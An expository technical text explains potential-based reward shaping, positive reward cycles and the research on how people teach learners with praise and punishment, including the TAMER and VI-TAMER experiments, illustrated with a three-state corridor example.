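The learner's actions have no influence on Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run starts. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same from best to worst. Averaging over runs gives the matching result for the value functions:

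V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

If we subtract one from the other, Φ(s) drops out. Every advantage is the same with and without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the result, for every bonus that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

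A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, for example, an extra 10 for entering G only doubles the reward, and going right remains best. If entering G had a reward of −5 instead, the learner should stay away, but the same bonus would lead it to enter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

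### Paying for value in the corridor

The best potential would seem to be V* itself, since it measures how good each state is in the long run. There are two ways to pay it, and they have very different effects. The designer can pay the learner V* of each state it arrives in, or pay the difference γV*(next) − V*(current). *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls paying the potential itself "direct" reward shaping. In the corridor, where V* is 8.1 at A, 9 at B, 10 at C and 0 at the goal, the learner receives these totals:

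| Move | Original reward | Plus V*(next) | Plus γV*(next) − V*(current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 8.1 | −0.81 |
| A, right | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B, left | 0 | 8.1 | −1.71 |
| B, right | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C, left | 0 | 9 | −1.9 |
| C, right | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the designer gives the learner a reward of V* for each state it reaches. A learner at B that finishes the task receives 10 for reaching C and 10 for reaching the goal, a return of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. If it shuttles between B and C instead, it receives 10, 9, 10, 9 and so on, a return of (10 + 0.9 × 9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 95, so it does better by never finishing.

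A myopic learner with the same rewards would behave optimally, because moving right has the largest immediate reward in all three states. If we keep the rewards fixed and raise the discount factor from 0, so that later rewards also count, shuttling becomes better than finishing at about γ = 0.09.

The difference doesn't have this problem. Its total for each move equals the optimal advantage from the corridor's first table. This holds in general because the total is the TD error of a learner whose estimates equal V*, and that error averages to the optimal advantage. Shuttling from B now has a return of −9 and finishing has a return of 0, both 9 lower than in the original task, as the theorem requires.

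In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) conclude from this identity that a myopic learner already acts optimally and that the discount factor a learner applies to these rewards doesn't matter. The most the learner can collect from any state is 0, so it has no future reward to weigh against the present one.

A designer who knew V* would have already solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess at V*. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building one from distances or subgoals. In one of their grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1, and moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. They estimated the value of a state as minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the learner has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential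 was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag.

### A procedure, and what breaks without it

To add a progress reward safely, a designer chooses a potential, sets it to 0 at terminal states, computes the difference in potential between successive states with the learner's own discount factor, and checks the added reward around loops of states before training.

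The potential should depend on the state alone. If it also depends on the action, the learner has to add the potential back before it chooses, as Behboudian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. At C, for example, the action values are 10 for right and 8.1 for left. If the designer gives right a potential of 3 and left a potential of 0, the learner ends up with values of 7 and 8.1. Unless it adds the potentials back, it goes left, although the designer meant to recommend right.

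Terminal states need a potential of 0 because the learner never leaves them, so it never loses the bonus it received for entering. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The learner receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With both potentials at 0, it receives 0 and 100, so it prefers the second.

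The right potential is less clear when an episode stops at a time limit. Grześ sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential when time runs out, because they do not count that state as terminal. The potential should be 0 if the learner treats the reward after the cut-off as 0, but should keep its usual value if the learner adds an estimate of the rewards it would have received with more time.

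Leaving out the discount factor is an easy mistake, since Φ(s′) − Φ(s) looks like the natural measure of progress. It adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct bonus at every step, which rewards the agent for staying in states with a high potential. Suppose the designer of the corridor thinks the prize is 20 rather than 10 and sets the potentials of A, B and C to 16.2, 18 and 20. Without the discount factor, starting at B and shuttling between B and C has a return of about 1.05, while finishing has a return of −7. With it, the returns are −18 and −9, so finishing is better even though every potential is twice as large as it should be.

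Checking the loops means adding up the discounted bonuses along a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state. For a loop of L steps from state s, the sum should be (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). If Φ(s) is negative, this is slightly above 0. That is not a fault, because the discounted bonuses over a whole run still add up to −Φ(s₀). A sum larger than (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) means that an error in the code has broken the cancellation.

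A progress bonus commonly changes the best behaviour when it rewards gains in potential but doesn't penalise losses. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a bonus with a learner that had to cross a small grid. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns a bonus of up to 0.118 each time. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted total of up to about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The learner failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this bonus.

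Designers who let a language model write the reward code have particular reason to check whether the rewards change the best behaviour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its machine-written rewards are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to preserve it. A bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile for the learner to delay the end of an episode. Giving a bonus only once, at a milestone, stops the learner from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route is best.

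### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential Φ to the initial value estimates. The proof compares two learners that each keep a table of estimated action values. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping bonuses. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonuses. If both go through the same experience, their estimates change by the same amount at every step.

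The reason is that both compute the same error. If Δ(s, a) is the total change in an estimate so far, then for each learner the error is:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The two potentials come from the reward for the learner with bonuses and from the starting estimates for the other learner. Their tables of action values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Both learners will therefore choose each action with the same probability if they use a rule that depends only on differences between action values, as most common rules do.

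In the corridor, an unshaped learner could start with both actions valued at 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 in C. Its first move left from C then gives an error of −1.9, so it immediately learns that the move was a mistake. A designer with a small table of states can get the full benefit of shaping this way without changing the reward. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful when there are too many states for a table.

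The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow a learner down. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time a learner needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its starting estimates are too low. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates are too high and actions have no random effects, because the learner overestimates actions it hasn't tried and so keeps trying new ones.

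### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. The sum still telescopes if the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state is the same value that was used when it arrived. Suppose the learner arrives at C while the potential there is 10, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to its reward. The designer then lowers the potential of C to 4. Leaving C now subtracts only 4, or 3.6 after discounting, so the learner keeps 5.4 of unintended reward.

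The remedy is to compute the credit for reaching a state with the version of the potential that will apply when the learner leaves it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the credit as γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where k is the version number. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change over time in this way without affecting the best behaviour. Bahrpeyma notes that the timing needs care in modern systems because many of them store old steps and learn from them again later, when the potential may have changed.

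*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result. Its method uses a model that processes both images and text to help build a potential, which it keeps improving throughout training. The learner's own value estimates can also serve as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that, in a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues, this helped learning in some environments and made it worse in others.

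*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that was meant to extend the guarantee to any bonus by turning the bonus into a potential that depends on state, action and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the best behaviour. They proposed gradually reducing the bonus to zero during training instead.

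### What a poor potential costs

The theorem covers which behaviour is best, but not how long a learner takes to find it or what the learner does in the meantime. If the designer of the corridor gets the direction wrong and gives A, B and C potentials of 10, 9 and 8.1, moving right at B has a total reward of −1.71 and moving left has 0. Going right is still the best policy, but a myopic learner would go left, and a far-sighted one has to discover the goal even though every bonus before it favours going left.

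Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such drawbacks in a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The learner used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and saw only a small area around itself. Two of the potentials used distance to the goal, one in a straight line and the other along the shortest safe path. Each row of the table is based on ten training runs with a seven-by-seven view.

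| Bonus | Average success during training | Success at the end | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Gains in straight-line potential, losses ignored | 0.00 | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the learner through the opening, which learners without a bonus often failed to find. Its advantage over no bonus was only just statistically significant here, but it was clearer when the learner had a five-by-five view. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to average success with either view.

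Shaping increased early deaths. The straight-line and shortest-path potentials are both negative until the learner reaches the goal, and both become 0 when an episode ends, so dying raises the potential and earns a bonus. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying has no advantage over a whole episode, because the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, but a learner at the start of training has not yet learned this. The straight-line potential also ignores the lava when measuring progress, which is probably why it caused more deaths than the shortest-path potential.

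In a real robot, each of those early deaths could be a crash. A guarantee about the best policy offers no protection against this.

Even the better potential sometimes failed. In a similar grid with a five-by-five view and a wall instead of lava, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without a bonus succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for standing still. At γ = 0.99, a learner that stays in a state with a potential of −1 receives 0.01 per step. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time did collect more undiscounted reward than successful ones.

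They tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the extra reward into a penalty and leaves the best behaviour essentially unchanged. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the extra reward cannot be the only cause. They suggest that the learner's limited view may have made the shaped values hard to estimate, or that their software's rescaling of rewards may have caused the failures, but they tested neither idea.

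*RECREG* (2026), which develops a method for keeping learners within safety rules, reports similar trouble with automatically generated potentials in a grid world. With its own method, learning became slightly less stable and settled on behaviour that was not optimal. With another algorithm, the learner became so cautious that it earned no reward. A different kind of shaping, based on cycles, improved the results in both cases.

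Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the speed of learning depends on how the designer defines the potential. A sensible test is to train the same learner several times with the bonus and several times without it, and score every run on the original reward. Runs that fail completely deserve separate attention, because an average can hide them.

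All of this assumes that the original reward describes what the designer wants. Potential-based shaping preserves the best behaviour under that reward, including any faults the reward causes. *medR* (2026), which learns treatment policies from hospital records, starts from a reward based on whether patients die but treats this as an incomplete definition of good care. It therefore redesigns the reward using potentials that measure a patient's health, and does not try to keep the original best policy.

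## What people mean when they reward and punish a learner

Before training begins, a designer can check a progress bonus for loops that would let the learner collect it repeatedly. People who praise and scold a learner as it goes along don't make this check, and they may not intend their praise as something to collect. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested two hypotheses about what people are doing when they teach this way.

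Suppose parents give their child candy for using the toilet. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, they are offering an incentive, and they expect the child to learn that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Under the communication hypothesis, they expect the child to reason that using the toilet must be right, because otherwise the parents would not have given out candy.

The two kinds of learning lead to different behaviour once the feedback stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work. If Allen had written clearly only to get praise, he should now stop, as an animal would give up a path that no longer leads to honey. But most of us would expect him to carry on, because he took the praise as information about good writing.

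### Two learners

Ho and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a model of the learner that the teacher might have in mind. In both models, the teacher responds to action aₜ in state sₜ with feedback fₜ, a number from −1 to 1. The reward-maximising learner treats this feedback as an ordinary reward:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of Eπ[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

In each state it picks the action with the highest Q.

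The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π*, which specifies the correct action in every state. It starts with a belief P(π*) about what this policy might be and updates it with Bayes' rule after a history h of actions and feedback:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

It then picks the action that is most likely to be correct, which means adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each action. To do this it needs to know how teachers respond to correct and incorrect actions. Ho and colleagues used these formulas:

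P(f | action correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−βf))

P(f | action incorrect) = 1/(1 + e^(βf))

The number β reflects how consistent the learner expects the teacher to be. Dividing the first formula by the second gives e^(βf), the factor by which feedback changes the odds that the action was correct. With β = 2, feedback of +1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and feedback of +0.5 by about 2.7. Feedback of 0 leaves them unchanged. Repeated praise makes this learner more certain that the action was correct, but gives it no incentive to seek more praise.

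In this model, feedback indicates only whether an action is correct. The 2017 paper argues that feedback works best as information about an action's value, which would also reflect how much better one action is than another.

### Why loops separate the two

Both learners behave the same way if the task is a single choice, such as pressing the right lever, or if the reward-maximising learner is myopic. An experiment needs a task with several steps in which the learner can go back to tell the hypotheses apart.

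Ho and colleagues used a grid of nine tiles in which a dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must avoid. The correct behaviour is therefore to move up twice and then right twice.

Suppose a teacher gives a dog +1 for each correct step, including any step out of the garden, and −1 for each mistake. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the house has a return of about 3.4. But the dog can step off the path into the garden just before the house, return to the path further back, and walk the same stretch again. The four steps of this loop get +1, +1, −1 and +1, and a dog that repeats the loop forever gets a return of about 5.8 from the start.

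The −1 is a clear sign that the dog has made a mistake, but it is too small to deter a reward-maximising dog, which loses 1 and can then collect another 3. A teacher who wants to train such a dog should either reward it only for entering the house or punish going back enough to deter it. Ho and colleagues prove that fixed feedback cannot teach a reward-maximising learner the target behaviour if any loop has a higher return. If people think of feedback as an incentive, they should avoid these positive reward cycles, or at least remove them when a learner starts to exploit them.

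### Feedback on single steps

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the dogs covered every possible step on the grid. Participants responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

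Afterwards the teachers judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all. For example, 35 of the 39 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises. The researchers used these judgements to check five loops for positive reward cycles without assuming how a dog weighs a scolding against praise. A two-step loop along the path counted if the teacher rewarded both steps, while a longer loop through the garden counted only if the teacher's own judgements implied that the dog would like it. By this measure, 36 of the 39 teachers produced at least one positive reward cycle.

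A loop with a net gain can be harmless, so the researchers also calculated what a reward-maximising learner would do with each teacher's feedback. At γ = 0.99, the learner would go round in a loop if trained on the feedback of any of 38 of the 39 teachers.

Experiment 1b tested whether people teach differently with physical and verbal feedback. They might use shocks and treats as incentives but scolding and praise as messages, in which case a slider with all four would mix two kinds of teaching. Of 80 new participants, half could give only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half could give only verbal feedback, from harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 participants produced a cycle, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

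### Teachers who rewarded places

The cycles show that the feedback was unsuitable for a reward-maximising learner, but they don't show that every teacher was marking correct actions. When Ho and colleagues grouped the teachers in Experiment 1a by the similarity of their feedback, only 15 of the 39 fell into a group that closely matched the action-signalling model. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. The remaining eight fell into several smaller groups.

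This second pattern, which the researchers call state training, fits neither hypothesis. A dog that tried to maximise reward could collect praise forever by walking back and forth along the path. A dog that took praise as a signal about its actions couldn't tell which direction was correct, because it would get equal praise for going up and going down. Most of these teachers understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, or assumed that it already saw the path and the garden as two kinds of place.

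Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had grouped the same data with a different measure of similarity and found 17 teachers of each type. Only one teacher in the experiment gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising learner. A program that interprets human praise should therefore allow that the person may be praising where it is rather than what it has just done.

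### One dog over several days

Teachers might praise every good step at first and stop once the dog has learned the task. Experiments 2a and 2b tested this with a single dog that improved over several days. The dog followed a script, but the participants believed it was responding to them. After doing the task perfectly for some days, it walked a six-step loop: up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to the start. Four steps are correct and two are mistakes. The table compares the total feedback for this loop with the total from Experiment 1a, in which a different dog took each step.

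| Experiment | Teachers | Perfect days before the loop | Average feedback for the loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | – | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| 2a | 37 | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| 2b | 41 | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

After two perfect days, 24 of the 37 teachers still gave the loop a positive total. After seven, the loop's average total was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the teachers still rewarded correct steps on the way to the house, with an estimated average reward of 0.43. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops may still have had a positive total, and that a teacher who wanted to remove the incentive could have stopped rewarding those steps.

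Neither model explains why the rewards shrank slowly. If praise only marks an action as correct, it should not shrink as the dog improves. The teachers may have been responding to how much the dog still had to learn, since in Experiment 2a their ratings of its ability closely followed its true chance of making a correct move (average correlation 0.95). In the three-state corridor, the advantage of a correct move over the learner's current behaviour likewise shrinks as the learner improves. The teachers may also have got tired of praising a dog that no longer made mistakes.

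### Learners that exploit the praise

In Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each experiment had 180 new participants, and each participant trained one of six programs for ten game days of at most ten steps each. Two programs were action-signalling learners with different initial beliefs about the target policy. The other four maximised reward: two were model-based and could plan a route using the layout of the grid, and two were model-free and learned by trial and error. One program of each type started with optimistic estimates for steps it had not tried.

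The researchers first checked with simulated teachers that all six programs could learn the task in the time available. A simulated teacher that punished backtracking and gave a large reward only at the house succeeded with every program. A simulated teacher that rewarded correct steps and punished mistakes succeeded mainly with the action-signalling programs.

The human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. They got all the learners to stay on the path, but in all three experiments they were clearly more successful at teaching the whole task to action-signalling learners than to reward-maximising ones. The reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise along the path without going into the house. The problem was worse for model-based learners than for model-free ones, so the learners that were better at maximising reward were harder to train.

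The teachers did not adapt their rewards to the kind of learner. In Experiment 3a, they rewarded the correct steps before the house equally in the two groups, and gave model-based learners slightly more than model-free ones. In Experiment 3b, where the programs never moved at random and their behaviour was easier to see, the teachers gave reward-maximising learners slightly more for the later steps on the path, which would have made looping more attractive. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and again the researchers found no difference in how people rewarded the two kinds of learner.

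### A message or a badly designed incentive

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as communication. Their evidence that the feedback fails as an incentive is stronger than their evidence that people mean it as a message. A teacher could intend to offer an incentive but fail to foresee that the learner could go in a loop to collect reward repeatedly. The researchers mention that these positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. One example is the program that learned to ride its bicycle in circles. The participants were also not told how the learner worked and had little time to figure it out.

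Whether people mean praise as an incentive or as a message makes little difference to anyone building a learner, because a learner that adds up the praise behaves wrongly either way. The distinction matters more for training teachers. Someone who meant praise as an incentive might change their feedback once they understood that the learner could repeat a loop to collect more of it, but Ho and colleagues did not test this.

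Ho and colleagues also designed the grid so that sensible signalling would create a loop, which it would not do in many everyday tasks. Their learners had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog might get tired of walking and go into the house. Experiments with virtual dogs and children cannot settle how real ones interpret praise. Ho and colleagues argue that real dogs and children are good at maximising reward, so either people are very poor at teaching them or these learners take feedback as communication. They think the second is likely.

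Both hypotheses could be partly right. Praise may work as a sign for "correct" because it is pleasant, and hardly anyone would use something painful, such as an electric shock, for the same purpose.

Outside such experiments, people can usually explain what they want. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people who taught social norms to a simulated robot both gave it instructions and evaluated its actions. Their choice between the two depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

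### Feedback that depends on what the learner seems to believe

The action-signalling model assumes that a teacher's response depends only on the state and the action. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, found that the response also depends on the learner's earlier actions. They asked 243 online participants to help a learner find one object among 64, which differed in six features such as shape and colour. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1 point. Participants could help only by rating each choice, from very bad (−2) to very good (+2).

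The learners followed a script. They all got the shape right on their second choice, and both shape and colour right on their third. On the fourth, every learner picked an object with two correct features, but not the same two:

| Correct features on the fourth choice | Average feedback |
|---|---|
| Shape, which had been right twice, and one new feature | −0.27 |
| Colour, which had been right once, and one new feature | −0.93 |
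| Two new features | −1.32 |

All three objects were worth 1 point and were equally similar to the target, so teachers whose ratings reflected either points or similarity would have rated them equally. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers wanted to be sure the learner had understood the earlier feedback before moving on to something new. However, shape was always the feature that had been right longest, followed by colour, so teachers who thought shape mattered most and colour next would have given the same order of ratings.

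If Sarin and Cushman are right, the same action can earn different rewards at different stages of teaching, and a program that averages them combines rewards that meant different things. Praise and criticism can even reverse in meaning. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer and others in which people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when the teacher did not know their ability, and the reverse when they believed the teacher did know it.

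### What a punishment communicates

Research on punishment between people has produced similar findings. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) reported four experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. They found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to be as effective as a harmful one, and sometimes prefer the harmless one. People also expect an offender to learn more when the message is easy to infer. These results are about what people expect, and harmless punishments may work less well in practice.

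Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which victims were more satisfied with a punishment if the offender understood the reason for it. They also cite two studies in which people punished without communicating anything, so sending a message cannot be the only motive.

The recipient of a punishment can also misunderstand its message. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at what someone did with punishments directed at the kind of person they are. When a recipient mistook one for the other, people's predictions of the recipient's future behaviour depended on which kind the recipient believed it was, not which kind it actually was.

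How people interpret a punishment depends on what they think of the person who gives it. *What people learn from punishment* argues that observers judge an authority's motives and legitimacy while learning which acts are wrong. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes a study in which participants rated a punished act for wrongness and the authority for selfishness, bias and concern for justice, before and after the punishment. How much their opinions changed depended on their initial beliefs about the act and the authority. A learner that ignores the punisher's motives may conclude that an act is wrong when the punisher was just biased.

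## Algorithms that learn from a trainer's feedback

Choosing an algorithm for learning from a human trainer also means choosing how to interpret the trainer's "good". It may mean that an action was correct, that it was better than usual, or that the learner is now in a good state.

### One trainer in the corridor

Suppose a trainer watches a learner in the three-state corridor and gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. There is no other reward, and the episode ends at G.

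If the learner treats this feedback as reward, its discount factor decides whether it ever reaches G. At C it can enter G for a return of 1. It can also step back to B, return to C and repeat this forever, for a return of:

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.82, so a learner with that discount factor never enters G. A myopic learner compares +1 with −0.5 in each state and goes right.

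Entering G is unattractive because it ends the praise. A designer can remove this penalty by sending the learner back to A whenever it enters G and counting the rewards that follow toward the same return. Going right then earns +1 at every step forever, which is the most this trainer ever gives. The table shows the returns from C.

| Discount factor | Enter G and stop | Shuttle between C and B | Keep going right, restarting at A |
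|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | 100 |

The restart works for this trainer but not for every trainer. If a trainer gave +1 only for the step from B to C and 0 for everything else, shuttling would earn praise every second step, while going round through G would earn it only every third step. A learner with any discount factor above 0 would then shuttle despite the restart.

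### Feedback as a complete judgement

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) uses a discount factor of 0. The reason, according to a project page from the University of Texas at Austin, is that a trainer's feedback can be a complete judgement of how desirable recent behaviour is in the long run. If it is, a learner that added later feedback to it would count the future twice.

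Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, divide TAMER into three parts. The first corrects for the delay in people's reactions. In their grid-world experiments, each step took about 0.8 seconds, and the program treated feedback as coming 0.15 to 0.4 seconds after the event, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a trainer presses the reward key 0.2 seconds after a new step begins, four-fifths of the possible delays place the event in the previous step, so a reward of +1 adds 0.8 to the previous step's score and 0.2 to the new one's.

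The second part fits a model R̂(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for each action in each state. The model can generalise to situations that the trainer has not commented on. The third part picks the action with the highest predicted score:

a = argmax over a of R̂(s, a)

In the corridor, the predictions approach +1 for right and −0.5 for left, so TAMER goes right everywhere. Learning is also easier than in most reinforcement learning, because the program only has to predict scores, not returns.

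The trainer has to do more work in exchange. The model represents the trainer's opinion of each action but not a goal, so the learner cannot work out another route if something blocks the usual one.

### Looking further ahead

Designers who write a reward in code rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Earlier projects with human trainers mostly used lower ones, such as 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead had a weight of about 0.13. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they suspected that praise was the reason.

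Trainers tend to give more praise than criticism. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the learner usually performs worst. Knox and Stone checked the feedback of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car, a task where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. All but one gave more positive than negative feedback, and that one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines in a game, and their trainers still gave more praise than criticism.

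A trainer who gives so much praise is likely to create a positive reward cycle. To see how a far-sighted learner would respond to such feedback, Knox and Stone took the 19 models that TAMER had learned from the mountain car trainers and used them as reward functions for another learner. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps with all 19 models, and at 0.99 it failed with 18. As the discount factor rose, the car collected more predicted praise and did worse at the task.

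Those trainers had been teaching a myopic learner, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk train a simulated robot in real time. The robot moved through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each trainer was randomly assigned a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and had one key for reward (+1) and one for punishment (−1). Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

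The robot used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which keeps the first two parts of TAMER and replaces the third with planning. It knows the layout of the grid, and about 40 times per step it goes through every square and updates its value:

V(s) ← maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

This is close to the best possible behaviour for the current model of the trainer. If the robot still fails at the task, the problem is its objective, not its planning.

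Fewer robots succeeded as the discount factor increased. Significantly fewer reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, while γ = 0.7 made no detectable difference. Each of these groups had only seven to ten trainers. After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive reward cycle, including half of the models from people who punished more than they rewarded.

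All the trainers of myopic robots gave more reward than punishment, but most trainers of robots with γ ≥ 0.99 gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". Trainers seem to have adapted their feedback to the robot, which Ho and colleagues did not find when people trained virtual dogs. However, the far-sighted robots also made more mistakes, so their trainers had more to punish.

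In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier paper on these two experiments, Knox and Stone wrote that if γ = 0 turned out to be best for human feedback, researchers might need to call the feedback something other than "human reward", to avoid confusion with reward in the usual sense.

### Starting again after the goal

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment with 107 trainers, sending the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal, as in the last column of the corridor table. The discount factor now made little difference as long as it was below 1, and the robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They describe this as the first consistently successful training of a far-sighted learner with live human feedback.

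The far-sighted robots had also learned something about the goal. Knox and Stone tested the robots that had reached the goal five times by starting them from ten squares away from the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the goal from all ten squares. When the researchers blocked the route two squares before the goal, 9 of those 19 found another way. Only one of 14 found another way at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower discount factors. Robots with different discount factors may have explored different squares during training, which could explain part of the difference.

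VI-TAMER needs a model of how the world works and must update every state many times per second, which is possible only in small worlds. Most algorithms for larger worlds mainly update states near the learner. Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER that plans up to 40 steps ahead from the robot's current position, and compared it with VI-TAMER at γ = 0.99. When the task restarted each time the robot reached the goal, the median robot took 70 steps to reach it for the first time with VI-TAMER and 250 with aVI-TAMER. Far fewer aVI-TAMER robots reached the goal ten times, and restarting made no significant difference for them.

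Knox and Stone suspect that praise keeps such a learner close to where it has already been. This can happen in the corridor with a restart at A. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the trainer has so far commented only on a step right from A (+1) and a step left from B (−0.5), so the model predicts 0 for every other step. If the learner updates every state, its values reflect that going on through C and G leads back to A and its praise. It values moving right from B at about 33.0 and moving left at about 32.8, so it goes on. A learner that has not yet updated C still values C at 0. It therefore values moving right from B at 0 and moving left at about 24.6, so it turns back, and the trainer never gets to praise the steps near the goal.

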